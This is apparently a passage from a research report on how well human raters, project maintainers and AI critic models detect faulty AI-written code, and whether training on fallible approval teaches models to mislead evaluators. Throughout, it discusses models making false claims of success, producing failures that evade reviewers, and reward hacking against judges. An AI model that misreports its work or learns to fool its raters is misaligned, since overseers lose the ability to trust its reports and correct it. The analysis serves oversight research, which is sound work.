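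### Experienced developers looking for known faults

Even raters who can program may miss faults. The best way to measure how often they do is to give reviewers code with faults the experimenters already know about and count how many they find. Several such experiments concern security. Some are more than a decade old, but they remain direct evidence about human reviewers because they tested people rather than AI systems.

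In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. None found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective, so selecting raters by years of experience may not improve reviews.

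A reviewer who misses one of seven vulnerabilities may still reject the code, because finding a single fault is enough to reject a false claim of success. If a reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding each of seven faults independently, the chance of finding at least one is 94%, while the chance of finding all seven is about one in 2,000. The same reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching the order-file repair, which has a single fault. So as agents improve and leave fewer faults in each piece of failed work, a rater of unchanged skill will catch a smaller share of it.

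Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of their apparent skill may therefore be a readiness to report faults, as with the suspicious rater in Lang and colleagues' model. Anyone who picks raters by the number of faults they report, without checking how many are real, could end up with raters who also fail a lot of good work.

In another experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that doesn't properly check its input. The order-file repair has the same fault, although an empty file poses no security threat there. Of the participants, 82.5% said they were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. They reviewed the code once, then again after a prompt. They found the fault much more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. The prompt helped, but many still missed the fault when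 there was no traditional attack to recognise.

This suggests that reviewers catch familiar kinds of faults more often than equally real but unfamiliar ones. An agent could learn to exploit this by admitting only the familiar faults. How often participants reviewed code also played a role in whether they detected faults in the experiment. It may therefore be better to ask raters how regularly they review code than how many years they have been employed.

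In related work, a significant number of developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once the researchers told them it was there. A candid failure report that names the empty file gives a rater the same kind of warning about the other agent's code, so it may help raters catch some failures they would otherwise miss. A general instruction to be careful gives the rater much less information.

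### Project maintainers reviewing agents' code

An outside reviewer who knows the programming language well may still not know what an open-source project needs, but the project's maintainers, who decide which changes it accepts, usually do. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

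The maintainers reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written to fix real issues in their projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades proposed fixes by running tests. All but 31 of the changes had passed. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for more work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could not run tests, because METR had uploaded the changes to old copies of the projects where the automatic checks no longer worked. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader. This put them in much the same position as a rater who reads "fixed, all tests pass" and can't run the code.

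Across all the issues, the maintainers accepted each of the five models' changes at roughly a third to a half of the rate at which that model passed the tests. Some of this gap came from strictness unrelated to AI. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

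That figure includes more than failed work, because the maintainers could reject a change for three reasons: it didn't fix the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. An agent's claim to have fixed the issue can be true even if a maintainer objects to verbose code. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the problems concerned only quality.

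METR tried a looser standard to check whether maintainers' fussiness explained the gap between their judgments and the test results. It counted a change as good if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human changes met. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Fussiness over the last details therefore can't explain most of the gap, although a working change could still fall below 80% because of poor quality.

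METR judged the tests against the maintainers' verdicts, so it couldn't count the faults the maintainers missed. It did get some evidence on their false alarms. If all 47 human-written changes were sound, the maintainers wrongly turned down 32% of them. In the earlier example where a caught false claim earned −1, honest reporting was the better strategy only if the false alarm rate stayed below 30%. The maintainers' rate would exceed that limit if a developer treated every request for changes as proof of a false claim. Under the looser standard, the rate would be about 15%, which is within the limit. Raters should therefore judge whether the code works separately from whether they would accept it.

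METR had found a similar gap before, with its own staff as reviewers. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted larger tasks, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% (±19 percentage points) of the issues, but the staff reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to accept. So people without a maintainer's knowledge of the project can also find problems that tests miss, at least in large changes.

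The proportion of bad changes may well be different for current agents, because the newest model in either study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. But the gap between tests and review is much older than these models. Researchers found that only 51.5% to 62.5% of the changes that older automatic repair programs produced, and that passed the tests on a standard set of Java bugs, were correct.

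Tests can also reject working code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, explains that this may happen when tests are written to check one particular solution. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of the issues. OpenAI had five experienced engineers review each task it suspected of being flawed, and passed disagreements on for further review. Establishing ground truth this carefully is expensive, and no developer could do it for every comparison used in training.

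### Why experienced engineers disagree

Skilled reviewers often reach different verdicts on the same code. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three experienced Google engineers judge 115 patches, or proposed code changes, that an AI agent had written for 48 bugs. Google's automatic tools had found the bugs, which included using memory before the program had stored anything in it. Every patch made the failing test pass. The engineers independently decided whether each patch was a valid fix, using a checklist written for that bug.

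The engineers agreed unanimously on 81 patches and disagreed on 34. In 15 of the disagreements, raters had overlooked requirements in the checklist. Another nine were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, and eight came from unclear checklists. Only two were about whether the code worked correctly. The engineers had more trouble keeping track of what a fix had to do than tracing what a given line of code does.

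Shi and colleagues didn't report a detection rate, but their figures allow an estimate if the verdicts the engineers reached after discussion are taken as correct. They judged 71 patches invalid. All three engineers had rejected 46 of these from the start, and one or two had accepted each of the other 25. Between 25 and 50 of the 213 individual judgments of invalid patches were therefore misses, which gives a detection rate between 77% and 88%. The same method gives a false alarm rate between 7% and 14%, because the engineers initially disagreed on nine of the 44 valid patches.

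Raters like these would catch failed code more than often enough for a preference comparison to reward admitting failure. But the estimate probably overstates how often engineers catch faults. A patch would count as valid if all three engineers missed its fault, and each engineer had a list of requirements derived from a known correct fix.

The checklists made a large difference to how well raters agreed. In an earlier trial, three raters used their own checklists to judge 52 patches for five bugs. Their agreement was only 0.31 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They differed over the root cause of the bug and what a valid fix had to do, and they sometimes misunderstood the code. When a rater judged the same patches again with a colleague's checklist, the rater's two sets of verdicts agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49.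 Three new raters who shared a carefully written checklist reached 0.66.

Written instructions can improve detection when they are specific to the job. An instruction to prefer honest reports doesn't help a rater find the crash in the order-file repair, but a checklist that includes "must work on an empty file" probably would. However, somebody must know the requirement beforehand. Shi and colleagues had an AI model draft the checklists from fixes that Google's engineers had already made, and people still had to revise 44 of the 50 drafts. New work has no finished fix to start from, and a developer who could list everything the code must do could turn most of that list into tests.

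The misses were also concentrated on certain patches. When Shi and colleagues had an AI judge apply the same checklists, it accepted 14 of the 25 bad patches that the engineers had disagreed about, but only 8 of the 46 that they had unanimously rejected. Some bad patches evidently look good to both people and AI systems. Another rater or an AI judge would therefore catch fewer of these patches than their average detection rates suggest, and an agent that learned to produce such patches would be hard to catch.

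### Putting crowdworkers and experts side by side

None of these studies had crowdworkers and domain experts review the same AI-written code, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much detection improves when experts replace crowdworkers. Subtracting one study's figure from another's would be meaningless because they measured different things. The crowd studies tested whether people could answer questions about programming, METR measured how often maintainers rejected code that had passed tests, and Shi and colleagues measured disagreement among engineers who had a checklist.

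The indirect comparison suggests that hiring people with programming skill should raise detection, because many unscreened crowdworkers lack the skill to spot even a simple fault like the empty-file crash by reading the code. The evidence doesn't otherwise show which group catches more failures. METR's maintainers knew their projects but couldn't run anything, and the crowd studies didn't ask anyone to test an agent's work. A screened crowdworker with an hour to run the code might well catch more failures than a maintainer who only reads it.

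The METR and Shi et al. studies also concentrated on code that had already passed tests, which leaves out the failures that are easiest to find. If tests expose 40% of all failures and raters who rerun them find 30% of the rest by reading, they detect 58% of failures overall (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3). But a coding agent runs the tests and fixes what they reveal before it reports, so the remaining failures are mostly ones that tests miss, and raters would find only 30% of those.

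These reviewers also did not read an agent's own account of its work, which might have drawn their attention away from a fault or towards one. The contractors whom OpenAI tested on inserted bugs, and the student evaluators in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, were in a position closer to a rater's. A direct comparison would give crowdworkers, experienced programmers and maintainers the same broken and working repairs, each with a report that claims success. Thorough hidden tests would establish which repairs worked, and half of each group could run the code. Each group's detection rate would be the share of broken repairs it rejected. The difference between the two halves would show how much of an expert's advantage a developer could get by giving ordinary raters more time and a working copy of the program.

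## Does training on fallible approval make failed work harder to spot?

The share of failures that raters catch depends on the kinds of failure as well as on the raters, and training changes which kinds occur. Raters mark down a failed repair if they notice the fault and reward it if they don't, so an agent trained on their verdicts produces more of the failures they miss. They then catch a smaller share, even when they check just as carefully.

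Suppose half of an agent's failed repairs crash on ordinary order files, and raters catch 90% of those. The other half return an average that is slightly too low, and raters catch 20% of those. Overall, they catch 55%. Now suppose a round of training makes each kind of failure more or less common in proportion to how often raters approve it. They approve 10% of the crashes and 80% of the low averages, so low averages come to make up eight in nine failures. Raters then catch about 28% of failures overall, although they are as good at finding each kind as before.

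If d_k is the detection rate for failures of kind k, and d is the average over all the agent's failures, one such round changes the average to

new d = d − Var(d_k)/(1 − d),

where Var(d_k) is the variance of the detection rate across those failures. When raters catch every kind equally often, the variance is zero and the average stays where it was. It falls most when raters are good at some kinds and poor at others. Real training doesn't follow such a simple rule, partly because a penalty keeps the model close to its original version, but it should push in the same direction.

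Training also favours work that succeeds, because raters approve it more often than failed work. An agent that can learn to do the job properly may therefore do so. Failures are most likely to become harder to spot when the agent cannot succeed, or when convincing failures are easier to learn than real successes.

### An experiment with student programmers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The researchers first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small coding model, to imitate correct solutions to problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming puzzles. Each problem has 34 tests on average, and they counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

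Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest of its APPS tests, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that most of the original model's programs could pass. The correlation between this reward and an evaluator's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. The correlation between true correctness and an evaluator's verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

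The researchers hired 20 people to judge the programs, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and kept ten after a trial. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write test cases and run the program on them. They earned the most for verdicts that were both confident and right. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

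After the model was trained, raters approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The share of raters' verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of incorrect programs that raters approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The first two figures also show that, if correctness stayed flat, nearly all of the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every correct program once and every wrongly approved program twice. That sum rose by 28.7 points, so with the share of correct programs unchanged, the share that were wrongly approved rose by about 14 points.

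The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original model's. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten evaluators still made more errors on the trained model's programs. With so few evaluators, the increase in errors is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

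### How the wrong programs changed

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, typically three to five, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model never saw the evaluators' tests during training. It had learned to pass simple tests in general, and people in a hurry write simple tests. In one pair of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues present, only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator, although it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

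The trained model's code also became harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branches and loops. An evaluator who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and these programs did well in tests.

Some familiar mistakes also became less common after training. Evaluators often looked first for code that might reach past the end of a list. One puzzle asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program checked the two people ahead of each customer, which fails at the front of the queue, and an evaluator spotted the problem just by reading the code. The trained model's program didn't make that mistake. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests an evaluator wrote.

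If raters in the running example have learned to test repairs with an empty order file, training like this could produce a repair that handles an empty file but miscalculates the average for some ordinary files. A rater who checks for the empty-file crash would be more confident in code that is no better.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed all its official tests. Evaluators judged its work on 160 of the original 250 problems. Its programs were correct more often, and the miss rate rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. Failures therefore became harder to spot under the two-test reward mainly because it accepted work that only looked right, and reinforcement learning need not have this effect.

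They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could find the wrong programs without a human reviewer. Similar probes had identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained a model to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. A detection method that works on faults a model was deliberately trained to produce may therefore fail on faults that arise from ordinary training.

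### What the fall in detection would do to candour

In preference comparisons, admitting failure earns a higher reward than hiding it only if evaluators detect more than half of failures. The evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after it. In the reward model, the score gap in favour of an admission would shrink from 0.87 to 0.08, leaving almost no incentive to admit failure.

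When raters score outputs separately, the change could reverse the incentive. In the earlier example with a threshold of 60%, the fall from 70% to 52% would lead the same raters, using the same guideline, to reward false claims more than admissions.

Wen and colleagues found larger increases in miss rates in a similar experiment on question answering. They used QuALITY, which contains questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. A Llama-2-7B model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The researchers trained one version of the model against a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on such arguments, and another against a general one, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers.

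| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Miss rate before and after | Detection rate before and after | Score gap favouring an admission, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 70.4%, 52.1% | 0.87, 0.08 |
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 59.0%, 34.9% | 0.36, −0.62 |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 53.3%, 29.8% | 0.13, −0.86 |

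The last column is calculated because none of the models could admit failure and the evaluators never compared an admission with a false claim. The calculation assumes that raters would catch failures just as often when comparing two outputs, and that they would prefer the admission exactly when they caught the failure behind the other report. It also assumes that the miss rate is the same on problems both versions got wrong as on all failures.

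The 52% for programming may well be too high, because Wen and colleagues counted evaluators who said they were unsure as not approving the program. An unsure rater hasn't found a fault, and may still prefer a program that might work to one whose author admits that it doesn't. The sampling plan implies that each programming rate is based on about 100 wrong programs, giving a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. The true rate after training could therefore be above or below one half, though the evidence that it fell is stronger.

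### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The worst affect question answering, where the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens during reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model being trained usually had to guess, and its only dependable way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively.

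The reward models had even less information. They scored the question, the two answers and the model's argument without the story, so they couldn't check whether a quotation was real and had little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the version that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. After the repairs, training raised it from 49% to 72%.

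Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains why the reward had risen while accuracy fell. But when they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompts must account for part of the difference. They also tested only for falling accuracy, and wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays flat. Checking for that requires people to judge the answers, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study.

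The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes had to write a program without being given all the requirements. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model to measure these effects. They consider it plausible that the limits contributed to the result, but would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of it.

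The original researchers replied in the same article. They say they built flawed rewards on purpose, to create a model they could study, but never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. In their view, hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They also say that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, though they accept that leading AI companies may be able to afford to train on full texts.

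The comparison with hurried raters is reasonable only up to a point, because a rater with three minutes can still look up one quotation, while these reward models could look up nothing. The reply also fits poorly with the original paper, which claims that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices" and, according to Chandna and colleagues, never mentions the cuts. The question-answering results show what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its reward model can't recognise one, but they are weak evidence about training in which both have the information they need.

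### What remains for code

The programming result is more convincing. Its reward was crude, but it came from running each program, so it contained information about whether the program worked. There was also a control trained on true correctness. If that control used the same limits on text and program length, as seems likely, those limits can't explain why training on the two-test reward misled evaluators so much more. They could still have made the effect larger, because a model that is often given only part of the problem has fewer chances to earn its reward with a correct program.

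The experiment suggests that training a coding model on a reward that checks about as much as a hurried evaluator can make its failures noticeably harder to spot, even for competent people with ten minutes and a working copy of the program. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used ten students, short puzzles and a small model. Wen and colleagues also measured whether people approved programs, not whether models admitted failure. A model given the option to admit failure during training might learn to do so before it learns to disguise its failures, particularly if evaluators detect a large share of them at the start.

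### Newer experiments with AI judges

Experiments with newer models have found similar effects with AI judges instead of human ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers and was not updated during training. Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less accurate.

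This result answers one objection to the question-answering experiment, because the model could solve most of the problems. At first it learned to solve more of them, and only later did it get better at winning approval for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that, without correct answers to check against, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The problem appeared sooner with an even weaker judge. Training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only after the team limited the length of the criticisms.

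Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often an AI judge approved wrong answers. Small Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems, judged their own answers, and were then trained to produce more of the answers they had accepted. They had to answer without showing their reasoning, which kept accuracy low. For the four-billion-parameter model, accuracy stayed at about 20% while the judge's overall approval rate rose from 72% to 94%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%.

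Zhou also had the original, untrained judge mark wrong answers from before and after training, to check that the answers had changed and not just the judge. On a smaller sample, this judge missed 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the miss rate did not rise for a control trained on true correctness. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so some of what the model had learned worked on judges it had never trained against. Even when an answer needed approval from all three judges on a panel of different families, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 44% to 55%.

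Zhou also shows that the gap between approval and success has a limit. If q is the share of work that succeeds, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

approval rate − q = (1 − q)m − qf.

The gap between approval and accuracy can never exceed 1 − q, the share of work that fails. When Zhou let the same model reason before answering, it started with 84% of answers correct, and after training, approval exceeded accuracy by only about nine points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Better models produce less failed work, but candour matters only when work has failed, so the relevant measure is the share of failures the judge accepts. At 54%, that share is already too high, because it exceeds the one-half threshold.

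These experiments graded answers to mathematics problems, not reports about work. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer by studying misleading language. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction rating. Its responses also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. This suggests that fallible approval can change how a model describes things as well as the work it produces, though the study doesn't measure how often a rater would catch a false claim of success.

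Zhou found that the judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problems itself, which it could for most of these. A rater could do something similar by writing down the correct average for several order files before opening the agent's report. This would expose a repair that returns plausible but wrong averages, but not a crash on an empty file unless the rater thought to include one.

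## How much do bug-finding AI critics help raters?

A rater who would never think to test a program on an empty file may still recognise the crash once someone points it out. This is the reasoning behind critic models, which are AI models that look for faults in another model's output and describe them. The rater then only has to check whether the faults are real. OpenAI tested the idea first on summaries and later on code.

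### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in three summaries for each passage and topic. A model wrote one summary, and a person wrote the other two, one in good faith and one to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to spot. For each summary, one person worked alone and another saw eight critiques from the model and could copy, edit or ignore them.

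People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, but they might just have accepted more complaints. The misleading summaries offer a better test because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. People found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques, give or take five percentage points.

Both figures are below one half. If raters caught failed code at these rates, the reward model would still score an admission of failure below a false claim of success, but the gap would shrink from −0.99 to −0.20. The comparison is rough because Saunders and colleagues studied summaries and told people to look for flaws.

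Help from the critic hardly changed the share of critiques that were valid (73% without help, 71% with it). But people wrote more critiques with help, so these figures imply that invalid critiques per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. When raters judge code, a single invalid criticism could lead them to reject a repair that works.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than the difficulty grew. They saw no clear sign, however, that larger models were closing the gap between recognising a poor summary and explaining what was wrong with it. So if a critic doesn't name a fault, that is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

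### How OpenAI trained a critic for code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to programming. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a GPT-4 model that quotes pieces of code and comments on what is wrong with each. They trained it in four steps and added a search for when it is in use:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT has written and inserts a subtle bug. In the running example, he might take a working repair and delete the line that checks for an empty file.
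2. He describes the bug as if he had found it in a code review. He also runs an existing critic on the code three times, and is supposed to make the bug trickier if the critic finds it every time.
3. He compares four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one made from his own description. He scores each on whether it mentions the inserted bug, whether it overlooks other serious problems, whether it contains trivial or invented complaints, and how good it is overall.
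4. As with InstructGPT, a reward model learns from the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the critic against it.
5. When the critic reviews new code, a search program has it write many critiques and picks one.

The search program makes the critic start each comment by quoting some of the code. It generates four versions of the critique, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each with another quotation. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

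reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more trivial complaints and more invented bugs. The developer can therefore make the critic more or less cautious without retraining it.

### Why known bugs help

Rating critiques has the same weakness as rating code. A contractor who hasn't noticed the empty-file crash can't tell that a critique overlooks it, and may prefer a critique that confidently describes a nonexistent problem. If he inserts the bug himself, he knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention.

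McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. Critics they trained without inserted bugs did far worse in automated tests. They suspect this was because contractors' disagreements about unaltered code had produced a poor reward model.

The drawback of having people insert bugs is that people don't make the same mistakes as models. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the bugs raters had already caught in ChatGPT's own answers. Without the search, CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic trained this way might flag a deleted check but not an agent's misunderstanding of which prices to average.

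### What experienced contractors missed

For comparison, contractors reviewed code and wrote their own critiques without help from an AI critic. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline items, though they declined only 4%.

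CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and so did ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Contractors also judged critiques without knowing who had written them. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

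McAleese and colleagues give three main explanations. The most important is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The contractors also lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The way the contractors chose the bugs doesn't explain the result, because choosing bugs that a critic sometimes missed would, if anything, make the test harder for critics.

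Since short reviews were the main cause, the contractors may have been better at recognising failed code than their results suggest. One serious bug is enough to reject a claim that the code works, but if a contractor stopped after finding a bug other than the inserted one, the experiment counted the inserted one as missed. Even so, 50 minutes and a working copy of the code were evidently not enough for these contractors to find many serious faults.

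### People and critics together

In another part of the experiment, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had written. They most often kept or deleted its comments, and less often rewrote them or added their own.

Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than those CriticGPT wrote by itself. The contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments. The teams invented fewer bugs and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, other contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors about 60% of the time.

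McAleese and colleagues separately tested whether critiques help people choose the right output, which is a different task from writing a better critique. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy.

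This result is discouraging because the experiment is closer to a preference comparison. But it used an early critic without the search, and only one critique per solution. McAleese and colleagues also had to sample many answers to find solutions to such hard problems. They suspect the critic failed because it had much less computing power to find the errors than they had used to find the solutions.

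### The "flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. A person reviewed each answer in which the critic reported a problem, using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers the first rater had marked as flawless.

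The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were presumably worse than average, so it doesn't show that critiques made raters four times as likely to find a problem. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the flawless answers, raters with critiques would have downgraded 0.25 × 0.24, or 6%, of them, the same share as raters without critiques. A fair comparison would have one group review the flagged answers with the critiques and another review the same answers without them.

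The experiment also had no ground truth, so some reviewers may have lowered a rating because of a convincing but false critique. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes over-rely on the critic and make labelling mistakes after seeing problems it has invented. But the reviewers often resisted the critiques. In 76% of the flagged cases, they didn't report a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

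### What the CriticGPT experiments left out

CriticGPT reviewed short answers, averaging about 400 tokens for those with inserted bugs, and couldn't open other files in a project. A coding agent's repair may depend on code in several other files, such as an invoicing program that expects the average in pence.

CriticGPT also never saw what ChatGPT had said about its code. McAleese and colleagues kept only the largest block of code from each answer, which would have removed any claim that the code worked. The experiments therefore can't show whether a critic would contradict a report that claims success, or whether a rater would believe the critic if it did.

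McAleese and colleagues also didn't train a coding model on the assisted ratings to see if it improved. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training, and warned that critics could introduce consistent errors. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing the assumption, but it had no human raters and didn't measure whether the model admitted its failures.

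### Critics that can search a whole project

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI critic that can search the whole project and run its code. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also reported many that weren't real. When it could also search the project and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

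Giving AI critics more material doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 proposed code changes, compares AI reviews based only on the changed lines with reviews that also draw on file contents. Adding the files without any structure made models worse at finding problems that depend on the surrounding code, which the paper attributes to diluted attention. An agent that looks up what it needs may avoid this decline.

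Several other benchmarks from 2026 measure how often AI reviewers find known problems in real projects:

- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 174 bugs in Python projects back to the changes that had introduced them, then had AI reviewers examine those changes.
- *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses problems that human reviewers had pointed out, and turns their comments into tests that a repaired program should pass.
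- Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench from 1,000 changes to open-source projects and 800 to one company's private code. People had found about half of the open-source bugs before the project accepted the change, and the rest afterwards.

| Benchmark | AI reviewers | Share of known problems found |
|---|---|---|
| CR-Bench-v2 | Best systems, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | About 33% |
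| CR-Bench-v2 | Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer | 8.1% |
| Code Review Agent Benchmark | Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent | About 40% |
| CRBugBench, open-source projects | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.7% |
| CRBugBench, open-source projects | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |

The results differ partly because the benchmarks tested different models on different problems. CRBugBench also gave each reviewer a copy of the whole project to explore, and counted a bug as found if any of the reviewer's top five comments identified it. In CR-Bench-v2, the simpler reviewers made a single pass over the changed lines. All four models tested found a larger share of the bugs when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

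The gap between 33% and 72% could decide whether admitting failure pays. Suppose a rater catches 30% of failures alone and accepts 80% of a critic's correct warnings, and the two don't tend to miss the same faults. With a critic that finds a third of the failures, she would catch

1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.8 × 1/3) ≈ 49%

of them, just short of the one half that a preference comparison requires. With a critic that finds 72%, she would catch about 70%. If the rater and the critic tend to miss the same faults, both totals would be lower.

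### Where these reviewers still fail

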